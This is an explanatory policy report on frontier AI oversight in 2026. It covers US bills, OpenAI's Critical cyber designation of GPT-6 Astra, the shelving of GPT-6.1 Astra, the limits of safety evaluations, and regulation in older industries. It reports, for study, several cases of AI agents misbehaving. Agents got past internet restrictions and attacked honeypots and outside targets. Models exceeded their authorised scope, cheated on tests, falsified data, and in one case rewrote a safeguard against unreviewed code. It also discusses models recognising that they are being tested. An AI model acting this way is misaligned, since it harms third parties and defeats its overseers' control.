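The review of Fable 5 focused on people misusing the model, and it is unclear whether officials examined what either model might do without being asked. In AISI's tests in late July, weeks after both releases, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions against real targets. AISI had switched off the classifiers, so this does not show that officials were wrong about the versions customers use. But the June order's threshold is based on hacking skill, so a model's tendency to exceed its instructions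 would not affect whether it meets the threshold.

The evidence of reduced danger is therefore weaker than for AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, when testers attacked the improved safeguards and reported that they were harder to defeat. The US government could produce similar evidence without revealing its methods by publishing how long a skilled team needed to get past a model's safeguards before and after the changes.

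### Bills in Congress

Despite its objections, Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law. Several members of Congress from both parties agree that voluntary arrangements are not enough. Tam describes proposals that would require pre-deployment evaluations, independent audits and incident reports, and create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. The shutdown proposals would revive an idea that state legislators largely dropped after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

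Other federal bills would change who does the work or what guidance companies receive.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Jay Obernolte's bill on CAISI | Give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise its funding | The House science committee advanced it on 25 June |
| FRONTIER Act | Put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework | Its bipartisan sponsors had introduced it by August |
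| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have NIST develop voluntary standards for protecting models and using AI in cyber defence | Two representatives introduced it on 22 October, and it went to the House science committee |

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers the first of these, and MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* covers the last. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to close or neglect, but even a permanent testing centre could not stop a release without a separate power. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Moving the decision away from the NSA would make openness easier, but a civilian agency could keep its criteria secret unless the law required it to publish them.

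By early December, there was no sign that Congress had passed any of the proposals for mandatory evaluations, audits or shutdowns. The administration was still relying on companies' promises. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz, describes a meeting that month at which companies committed to hiring, by the end of the year, the external auditors promised in September's White House accord. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

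## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: what safety tests show and when they change a decision

In June 2026, US officials decided when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could reach the general public. In September, OpenAI made two similar decisions on its own. It released GPT-6 Astra but withheld the model's strongest hacking abilities from most customers, and it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

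No law required either decision. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but does not specify any test result that must stop a release. The European Commission could order a model off the market, but had only asked developers for information. OpenAI acted on its own tests, so the value of both decisions depends on how much those tests can reveal.

### How Astra reached the "Critical" level

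Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical, the top level for cyber risk, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September, the first time it had placed any model at that level.

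The simplest evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to get as close as it can to running its own code on the target. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different flaw from memory, and used that to break in.

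OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control in 31.5% of attempts, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. The two tests are scored differently, but the drop from 100% suggests how much a familiar test can overstate a model's ability. Astra also found two previously unreported flaws during this test.

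OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra real software to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a widely used browser, though the experts found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

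Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, found slightly less capability. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. Irregular also observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

To its credit, OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of its Critical threshold. It could have argued against the Critical label by citing Irregular's result, or by claiming that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. It had this choice only because it both wrote the threshold and judged whether the model had reached it.

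### What the designation changed

The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model both during development and after release. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, isolated its training more strictly, and set up monitors that alert staff who can stop a run. The company paused internal work that did not meet these conditions. Astra also had to pass alignment evaluations before employees could use it widely as a coding agent.

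A limited set of organisations received Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it over the following days. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a small group of testers would be the first to use it for advanced security work, followed by approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The restriction made a large difference to what the model would do. When OpenAI asked Astra to write code demonstrating that a flaw was exploitable, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of the requests and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they cover ordinary requests rather than determined attempts to get past the safeguards. OpenAI also had four private companies attack the safeguards before launch, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

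OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate users' harmless work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A customer using ChatGPT may be able to review the interruption and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API will stop.

OpenAI said it delayed the release to strengthen and test protections against criminals using the model and against the model taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. An internal safety group recommended the release, and the company's leaders approved it. OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first warning, so the designation changed the product and delayed its launch but did not prevent it.

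### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused work several times that summer and autumn, and the pauses had different causes.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face | Some frontier training, including part of Astra's | To improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| Until 28 August | A large training run for future versions of Astra | To set stricter safety requirements for the run |
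| Late September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Agents had got past restrictions on their internet access |
| October | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Reports differ on what led to the September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traced it to the escape during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

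A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in the company's internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This tendency to exceed its instructions is an alignment failure, and it led OpenAI to withhold the model from the public altogether. OpenAI had only restricted GPT-6 Astra, because of its strong hacking capability.

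The difference makes practical sense. A developer can limit a dangerous skill to a few customers it trusts, but this is a much weaker safeguard when the model may ignore the limits those customers set. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons, since another attack by its agents would have brought more lawsuits and perhaps stricter laws.

Outsiders have less evidence about the shelved model than about the released one. Under SB 53, a company must publish a summary of its risk assessments only for models it releases, though the state may learn something from the confidential reports on internal use. Details of the failure would help other developers, who may be about to train a model with the same problem.

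### Tests that disagree about the same model

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, and most of the published comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol support this. One does not.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted system outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or refusal of access | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in office tasks | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
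| Falsified data in a research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first test recreates the conditions of the July attack. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents had been working on, and added an easier target nearby as a *honeypot*, a trap that a well-behaved model should leave alone. OpenAI ran the test without its normal cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot more than half the time, while Astra never did.

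AISI designed the last test after models attacked real open-source software projects. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that the real target uses. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other AI models standing in for the internet, so no real project was at risk.

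The figures of 29.2% and 6.3% come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the rate does not estimate how often the version customers use would attack anyone.

Other results from AISI's test, included in the system card, show how much the instructions matter. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The difference between 12% and 29.2% probably reflects other changes in the set-up or in what counted as an attack.

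In every run from a group that AISI had picked as likely to go wrong, Astra's written reasoning included a discussion of what was in scope, so it did not simply overlook the limits of its task. Across the test, Astra often requested permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

Astra improved greatly on OpenAI's test but did worse on AISI's. One possible reason is that AISI's figure counts completed attacks, and a more skilful model will complete more of those it starts. Another is that OpenAI trained Astra to avoid cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, and this training may have carried over better to the honeypot than to an open-source project on the internet. Either way, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's tests would have had too favourable a picture of Astra.

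### Why a capability score is usually a lower bound

A capability evaluation records what a model did with the time, tools and instructions the testers gave it. Someone else may get better results from the same model with a better prompt, extra software or a larger budget. For this reason, OpenAI describes its evaluations of Astra as a lower bound on its capabilities. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

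Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks 60 questions about practical laboratory problems that someone making a weapon might face. OpenAI treats a score of 80%, the level of a group of experts, as a warning sign. Astra answered 63% correctly but declined to answer many of the questions. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, its score is 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure because a jailbreak might get Astra to answer the questions it refused.

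Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. Memorised answers did this on ExploitBench, and cheating can too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's hacking exercises with clear rules, the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, some unfinished versions of Astra used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many answers were correct. OpenAI is retiring that test.

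Testers can also run out of hard enough tasks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In June, it said that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust either. Regulators therefore could not use these tasks to enforce a legal limit of 20 hours, even though METR's measure is one of the most widely used in the field.

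### What zero failures in 300 trials can prove

Suppose a developer gives a model 300 tasks in which it could exceed its authority, and it never does. The developer wants to know how high the true failure rate, *p*, could still be. If the trials are independent, the formula for years without a catastrophe applies, with trials in place of years:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A company whose agents carry out 100,000 similar tasks a day could therefore have up to about 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million trials without a failure.

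The same kind of calculation gives a range for some of the published results on Astra.

| Result | Observed rate | Range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 trials (the example) | 0% | Up to 1% |
| Apollo: no false data in 20,000 runs after a warning about the harm | 0% | Up to 0.015% |
| AISI: 2 attacks in 500 runs with the internet ruled out | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| AISI: 60 attacks in 499 runs with the internet not mentioned | 12% | About 9% to 15% |
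| OpenAI: 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 0.063% | 0.04% to 0.09% |

These ranges account only for chance and assume that the trials are independent. Running one task 300 times tests one situation thoroughly but gives little evidence about others. OpenAI notes that its honeypot test covers only two planted systems, so even a very large number of runs would leave most kinds of unauthorised action untested. Agents in real use may not act independently. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents learned from each other's discoveries, so one agent's failure made failures by others more likely.

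The second limit is that the result applies only to situations like those in the test. AISI's two rates differ by a factor of 30, though the testers changed only how the instructions described the limits of the task. A developer that tested only the stricter version, however many times, might have estimated a rate of 0.4% and then seen a rate closer to 12% when a customer forgot to mention the internet in the instructions.

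OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by using real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees, replayed each one up to its last stage, and let Astra finish it with simulated tools. A monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission. It flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. That is an improvement if the monitor is accurate, but Astra's rate would still mean more than 600 serious flags in a million tasks. In one case, Astra rewrote a safeguard against unreviewed code to allow an exception.

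### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, weakens this assumption. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) gave models a mixture of tests and real exchanges and asked them to tell which was which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

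That study asked the models directly. Evaluators now also look for cases where a model raises the subject itself in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this in 41% of its Astra samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 51% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo had only three days for testing. It concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it observed was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

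More realistic tests produce fewer signs of evaluation awareness. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such signs 9.6% of the time, versus 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it noticed the test, but does not rule that out, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI also found that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than that of earlier models.

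A model that suspects it is being tested may look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was sure nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. But models from other companies have decided that a real environment was fake and then attacked it. AISI was running further experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

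Disguising tests better can help, but testers leave many clues. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an agent, OpenClaw, in a closed test environment with measures to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. If a regulator ran the same official test on every model, developers and their models would have even more clues to recognise it by.

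### "Safetywashing" and what safety benchmarks measure

An older criticism is that many tests labelled as safety tests measure general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues statistically combined dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then compared the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

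On several popular safety benchmarks, including some for truthfulness and ethics, ranking models by safety score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by capability. A company could therefore train a larger model in the usual way, watch its safety score rise, and announce progress on safety. The researchers called this safetywashing. Scores on other benchmarks, such as those that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, had little connection with capability. On tests of knowledge useful for weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

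A safety property can matter even if it correlates strongly with general capability. A model that gives fewer false answers is safer for a patient asking about a drug, whatever caused the improvement. The study is more relevant to deciding what to fund or require, because a law that demands a higher score, or a grant to improve it, may achieve nothing extra if the score will rise anyway as models grow. The researchers recommended that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report how closely it follows general capability.

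The study covered models from 2024 and earlier, mostly answering questions rather than acting as agents. OpenAI's results for the GPT-6 family offer a rough way to apply the study's idea to newer tests. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Sol to be about as capable at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol. On an updated version of the honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the trap in 59.6% of cases, while GPT-6 Sol never did. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna attacked in 19.7% of cases, so within the older generation the more capable model misbehaved more often.

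The honeypot score therefore reflects more than ability. OpenAI's alignment training is the more likely cause of the improvement, much as AISI's researchers attributed stronger jailbreak defences to deliberate effort. The comparison covers only OpenAI's models on a test OpenAI built, and AISI's results for Astra are a reason not to assume that the improvement extends to every setting.

### Why imperfect tests can still justify a decision

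The best reply to all these criticisms is that tests have found real dangers before release that a review of OpenAI's documents would have missed. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's experts learned that it could break into an up-to-date browser, and the company reported the flaws to the software's makers. Internal tests also revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's problem with scope before any customer could rely on the model.

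Most of the weaknesses described above cast more doubt on good results than on bad ones. A model that fails to break into a browser may have lacked the right tools or held back, but a single success shows that it has the ability, provided that someone confirms the attack works. Even after 300 clean runs, a problem could still occur in 1% of runs. Stopping a release because of a bad result is therefore easier to defend than approving one because of a good result.

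Bad results on tests of a model's tendencies are less conclusive, as AISI's doubts about its simulation show. They can still justify caution when waiting a few weeks would do far less harm than the model might. This was roughly OpenAI's position with GPT-6.1 Astra. It chose differently with GPT-6 Astra, which it released even though the system card described simulated attacks on open-source projects.

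OpenAI could defend the difference by pointing out that the public version of Astra has classifiers that AISI's test left out, and a monitor that can stop an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's own tests also suggested that Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. But Sol is a low standard, given how it behaved in the honeypot test, and comparing Astra with its predecessor does not determine how much misbehaviour is acceptable.

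A regulator that wanted to use such tests to decide whether a model can be released would have to set that limit before seeing the results. It could, for example, allow release only if a model with its normal safeguards attacks outside targets in fewer than one in 1,000 runs of a test designed by someone other than the developer. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs with no attacks. The developer would not know the scenarios in advance, and the regulator would need to replace them as models learned to recognise them.

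## Oil platforms, aircraft, factories and medicines: where effects on safety have been studied

Frontier AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on catastrophic risk, but older industries have longer records. Investigators have reconstructed some of their worst accidents in detail, and where harm is common, economists have compared firms with and without a rule. The evidence is still thin. The National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, studied pipelines and offshore oil in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) and concluded that claims about the merits of different kinds of rule are "too often anecdotal".

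### Piper Alpha and the duty to argue that a platform is safe

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people.

A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, traced the leak to poor communication between shifts. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not gas-tight. When another pump failed that evening, the night shift started the first one, not knowing that its valve was missing. The platform had a system of written work permits to prevent this kind of mistake, but staff did not follow it properly. After the fire began, neighbouring platforms made it worse by continuing to pump into connected pipelines.

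British offshore rules were then largely prescriptive, and government inspectors visited platforms to check that operators followed them. One had visited Piper Alpha weeks before the explosion, but Cullen thought the visit too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. In 1990 he recommended that every operator produce a safety case. The operator would have to study how a major accident could happen on its own installation and satisfy the regulator that it had controlled the risk. Regulations made this a legal duty in 1992. Britain's nuclear industry had formally used safety cases since 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

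A safety case links claims to evidence through explicit arguments. For example, an operator might claim that workers can shelter from a fire until rescuers arrive. It could argue that the shelter's walls will withstand the heat for longer than the available fuel can burn, using fire tests on the walls and calculations of the fuel supply as evidence. An inspector could then ask whether those calculations include the fuel that would reach the fire if a neighbouring platform kept pumping.

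This combines compliance with safety research. The law requires a document, but an operator needs to investigate its own platform to write a good one. The operator must also satisfy the regulator before it starts work. Britain kept some specific rules too, such as requiring lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board.

The regulator needs experts who can challenge the argument. The National Academies describe British officials spending days on an installation, talking to workers and checking whether they follow the plan. Britain and Norway each employ relatively large expert staffs, and together they oversee fewer than 500 installations. The American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and they mostly used checklists. When the agency introduced a management-based rule, it required operators to hire outside auditors, partly because it struggled to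 recruit its own.

### Fewer leaks, but no clear comparison

Britain's Health and Safety Executive began collecting reports of offshore oil and gas leaks in October 1992. Leaks are frequent enough to count, and they are a better proxy for disaster than ordinary injuries because the Piper Alpha explosion began with a leak. Reported leaks fell considerably over the next two decades, though they rose in some years.

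It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to safety cases. The records began only months before the new regulations took effect in 1993, so they cannot show whether leaks were already declining. All British platforms came under the rules at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Operators were also improving their equipment and carrying out Cullen's other recommendations.

Britain has not had another platform disaster on that scale, but this is also only weak evidence that the new rules worked. Companies had produced oil or gas in British waters for about 20 years before Piper Alpha, and one such disaster in 20 years suggests an annual probability of very roughly 5%. At that rate, the chance of 30 years without another would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, even if the new rules had achieved nothing.

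### A safety case that missed the fire

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led an independent review of the disaster and reported in 2009. He concluded that escaping fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The danger came from the aircraft's design and had existed for decades, so a careful safety case should have identified it. But BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The ministry's team then wrongly classed the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

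Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way to document that belief, so it became a paper exercise. He suggested renaming it a "risk case" to encourage authors to look for danger rather than set out to prove safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea.

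The review is strong evidence of how one safety case failed, but it cannot show how often others do. Haddon-Cave also knew which hazard had caused the fire, whereas the original team had to pick it out from many. That advantage of hindsight does not excuse an adviser who failed to read the reports. The Nimrod safety case had people in every role a good system needs, including an independent checker, but none of them seriously tried to prove the aircraft unsafe.

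### Did planning duties reduce pollution?

Factories release toxic chemicals often enough for economists to study the effects of rules statistically. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required factories to review their production and plan how to reduce toxic chemicals, but did not require specific reductions or methods. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 factories and compared changes at those covered by such laws with changes at the others. Releases fell more at the covered factories, which were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by changing a production process.

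This is some of the best evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do, even when the law does not require a particular result. The main doubt is that states were not chosen at random, and those that pass such laws may also have stricter inspectors or more public pressure on polluters. Comparing changes rather than levels removes the effect of fixed differences between factories, but not the effect of other changes that happened at about the same time as the law.

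Bennear also had to rely on factories' own reports of their releases. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans, regulators' ability to monitor factories could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. Some of the measured reductions might therefore reflect changes in reporting. The Gujarat audit experiment avoided much of this problem by sending independent technicians to remeasure pollution. Total weight is also an imperfect measure of danger, because some chemicals can do far more harm per kilogram than others.

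According to the National Academies, Bennear's paper and two others suggest that the benefits of planning are also hard to sustain, because planning becomes a "paperwork exercise" for at least some firms. A factory's first review may reveal a wasteful process that is cheap to fix. Once managers have made the easy changes, later plans bring smaller gains for the same effort.

Thresholds can also lead companies to avoid a rule in ways that increase danger. The National Academies describe a study in which some small firms moved hazardous chemicals off-site to fall below the limit for a risk management rule, and some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage. AI laws that use computing power or revenue as a threshold could also encourage companies to rearrange their work to stay below it, though regulators would have far fewer frontier developers than chemical users to watch.

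### Randomly selected inspections in California

Workplace inspections provide clearer evidence that compliance-based regulation can reduce harm. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected.

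| Outcome | Estimated change after inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 9.4% lower | 2.1% to 17.7% lower |
| Cost of injuries | 26% lower | 8.3% to 51.3% lower |

The intervals are wide, so the true effect on injuries could have been small or twice the estimate. The researchers found no evidence that the inspections reduced jobs or sales, or put firms out of business. Levine testified to Congress in 2012 that there were signs the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years.

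The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the records that inspectors check. This matters because an inspection can lead a firm to record injuries it previously left out. Levine notes that very large factories more than doubled their reported injury rates in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined several plants for poor record-keeping. Anyone relying on those records might have concluded that enforcement made work more dangerous.

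Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, but the US Department of Labor's review classified it as nonexperimental and rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms had been in the original pool, so they constructed a comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited. However, the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the later difference.

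An inspection may work because a firm fixes violations, learns from the inspector, or pays more attention to safety. In each case, the inspector can help only if the rules and advice address real causes of injury, which workplace regulators have had decades to learn. An AI inspector who checks whether a practice network connects to the internet is likewise checking for a known danger. But if the inspector checks whether a company followed its own vague framework, there is no such assurance that following it prevents harm.

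### Drug approval makes companies produce evidence

Medicine is the clearest case in which the law requires companies to do research. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could be a model for regulating AI. They call its system *approval regulation*, in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may continue.

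A company normally tests a new drug on animals, then for toxicity in healthy people, and then for safety and effectiveness in larger trials with patients. The FDA can follow the trials as they happen, and it reviews a large file of results before the drug goes on sale. Afterwards, it can require further studies, change the warnings or remove the drug from the market.

Requiring FDA approval before sale gives companies a reason to do more research, because the FDA usually demands stronger evidence than a company would want before selling its own product. The newest drugs tend to earn the most, so companies also want to keep the FDA's trust for future applications. This pressure weakens once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to do further studies and had fulfilled only 26 five years later.

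Studies after approval matter because trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 1,000 people would suffer liver failure if a million took the drug. The same calculation applies to AI failure rates.

Researchers can more easily show that requiring drug approval produces research than measure how many lives it saves. The same rules apply to every company in the country, and medical science has improved at the same time, so there is no simple comparison group. Strict approval requirements can also cause deaths by delaying an effective drug. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether drug approval is the best policy even for medicine.

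### Would the same system suit AI?

Drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | The company tests and sells a defined molecule | Developers and customers can change a model's behaviour through further training or added software |
| Known developers | Companies register new drugs before human trials | A few large companies lead now, but cheaper training could allow many others to join |
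| Known harms | Specialists know to look for problems such as liver damage and can estimate how common they are | Testers may not have imagined the worst failures or be able to estimate their probability |
| Visible testing | Hospitals, statisticians and regulators know about the trials | A developer can test a model without anyone outside knowing |
| Little danger before sale | An abandoned drug can usually stay safely on a shelf | A thief could steal an unreleased model, or the model could cause harm during development |

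Carpenter and Ezell think the two most serious problems are that testing requirements and restrictions on development would be hard to enforce, and that catastrophic AI risk has no well-established indicators. Drug regulators, by contrast, usually work with defined harms and large samples. As an example of testing for the wrong danger, they cite the financial stress tests done before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

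The July attack on Hugging Face strengthens the case against copying the FDA's system in one respect, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models. Approval required only before sale would have come too late. An AI regulator might also need to approve large training runs or dangerous tests, and it would have to decide before the results existed.

There are also good arguments for adapting the drug approval system to AI. The largest training runs need data centres whose operators can observe the training, which would make it harder to train a frontier model in secret. Few companies may be able to afford such runs. Drug approval also began without modern clinical trials, and regulators and scientists improved their methods together over many decades. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the US government act against most drugs only after they were on sale. The US began requiring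 review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962.

Strict rules in one country do not necessarily lead others to offer weaker ones. European drug regulation was once less demanding than America's but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now think Europe's is stricter. This is encouraging for international AI rules, though a country could gain a larger military or economic advantage from weak AI rules than from weak drug rules.

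Drug regulators also use surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome of interest. A shrinking tumour, for example, can be evidence that a cancer drug will help patients live longer. Researchers debate how well surrogates predict outcomes, but they can compare them with what later happens to patients. An AI regulator could use the hours needed to defeat a safeguard as a surrogate for the risk of an attack, but it could not yet check that measure against a record of catastrophic attacks.

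Learning by stages has a serious drawback for catastrophic risk. Drug regulation improved partly through crises, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI failures could leave conditions that are hard to escape. This favours starting with stronger controls than the early drug laws had, even though officials have less evidence for designing them.

### Why fewer injuries may not mean fewer disasters

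A 9% drop in workplace injuries does not imply a 9% drop in the risk of an explosion, because falls and crushed hands have different causes from a gas leak that spreads through a platform. The National Academies say that reducing ordinary injuries offshore may have little discernible effect on the risk of catastrophic events. Such events often result from several interacting faults, such as a missing valve, a confused handover and a neighbouring platform that keeps pumping.

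In April 2010, managers visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cause lost working time. The rig exploded the same day, killing 11 people. The injury record may have been accurate, but it was a poor measure of the risk of losing control of the well.

The same mistake is possible with AI. A company could reduce false answers or offensive replies among millions of customers without making an agent less likely to attack another network. Near misses are a better guide to the risk of disaster if they share its causes. The American offshore regulator set up a confidential near-miss reporting system, and the National Academies suggest that its data might be used to identify measurable events closely linked to catastrophes. A regulator could then set limits on those events.

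Even good near-miss data become less useful when the product changes quickly. Engineers know a great deal about how metal weakens and fires spread, and an aircraft type may fly for decades. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. Safety engineers have had little time to learn how either model fails, and they have no agreed account of how training produces dangerous behaviour. A long operating record can create false confidence, as it did with the Nimrod, but with almost no record it is hard to establish even the ordinary failure rate.

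### How safety engineers judge AI safety cases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and AISI began researching them in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, find that most proposals use the term "safety case" without using enough of the method.

Their main criticism is that AI researchers usually make the safety argument when a model is nearly ready for release, based on testing it for dangerous abilities and finding none. In established industries, a safety case begins during design and continues until the product goes out of service. Engineers call an aircraft engine safe because they reduced known dangers throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence.

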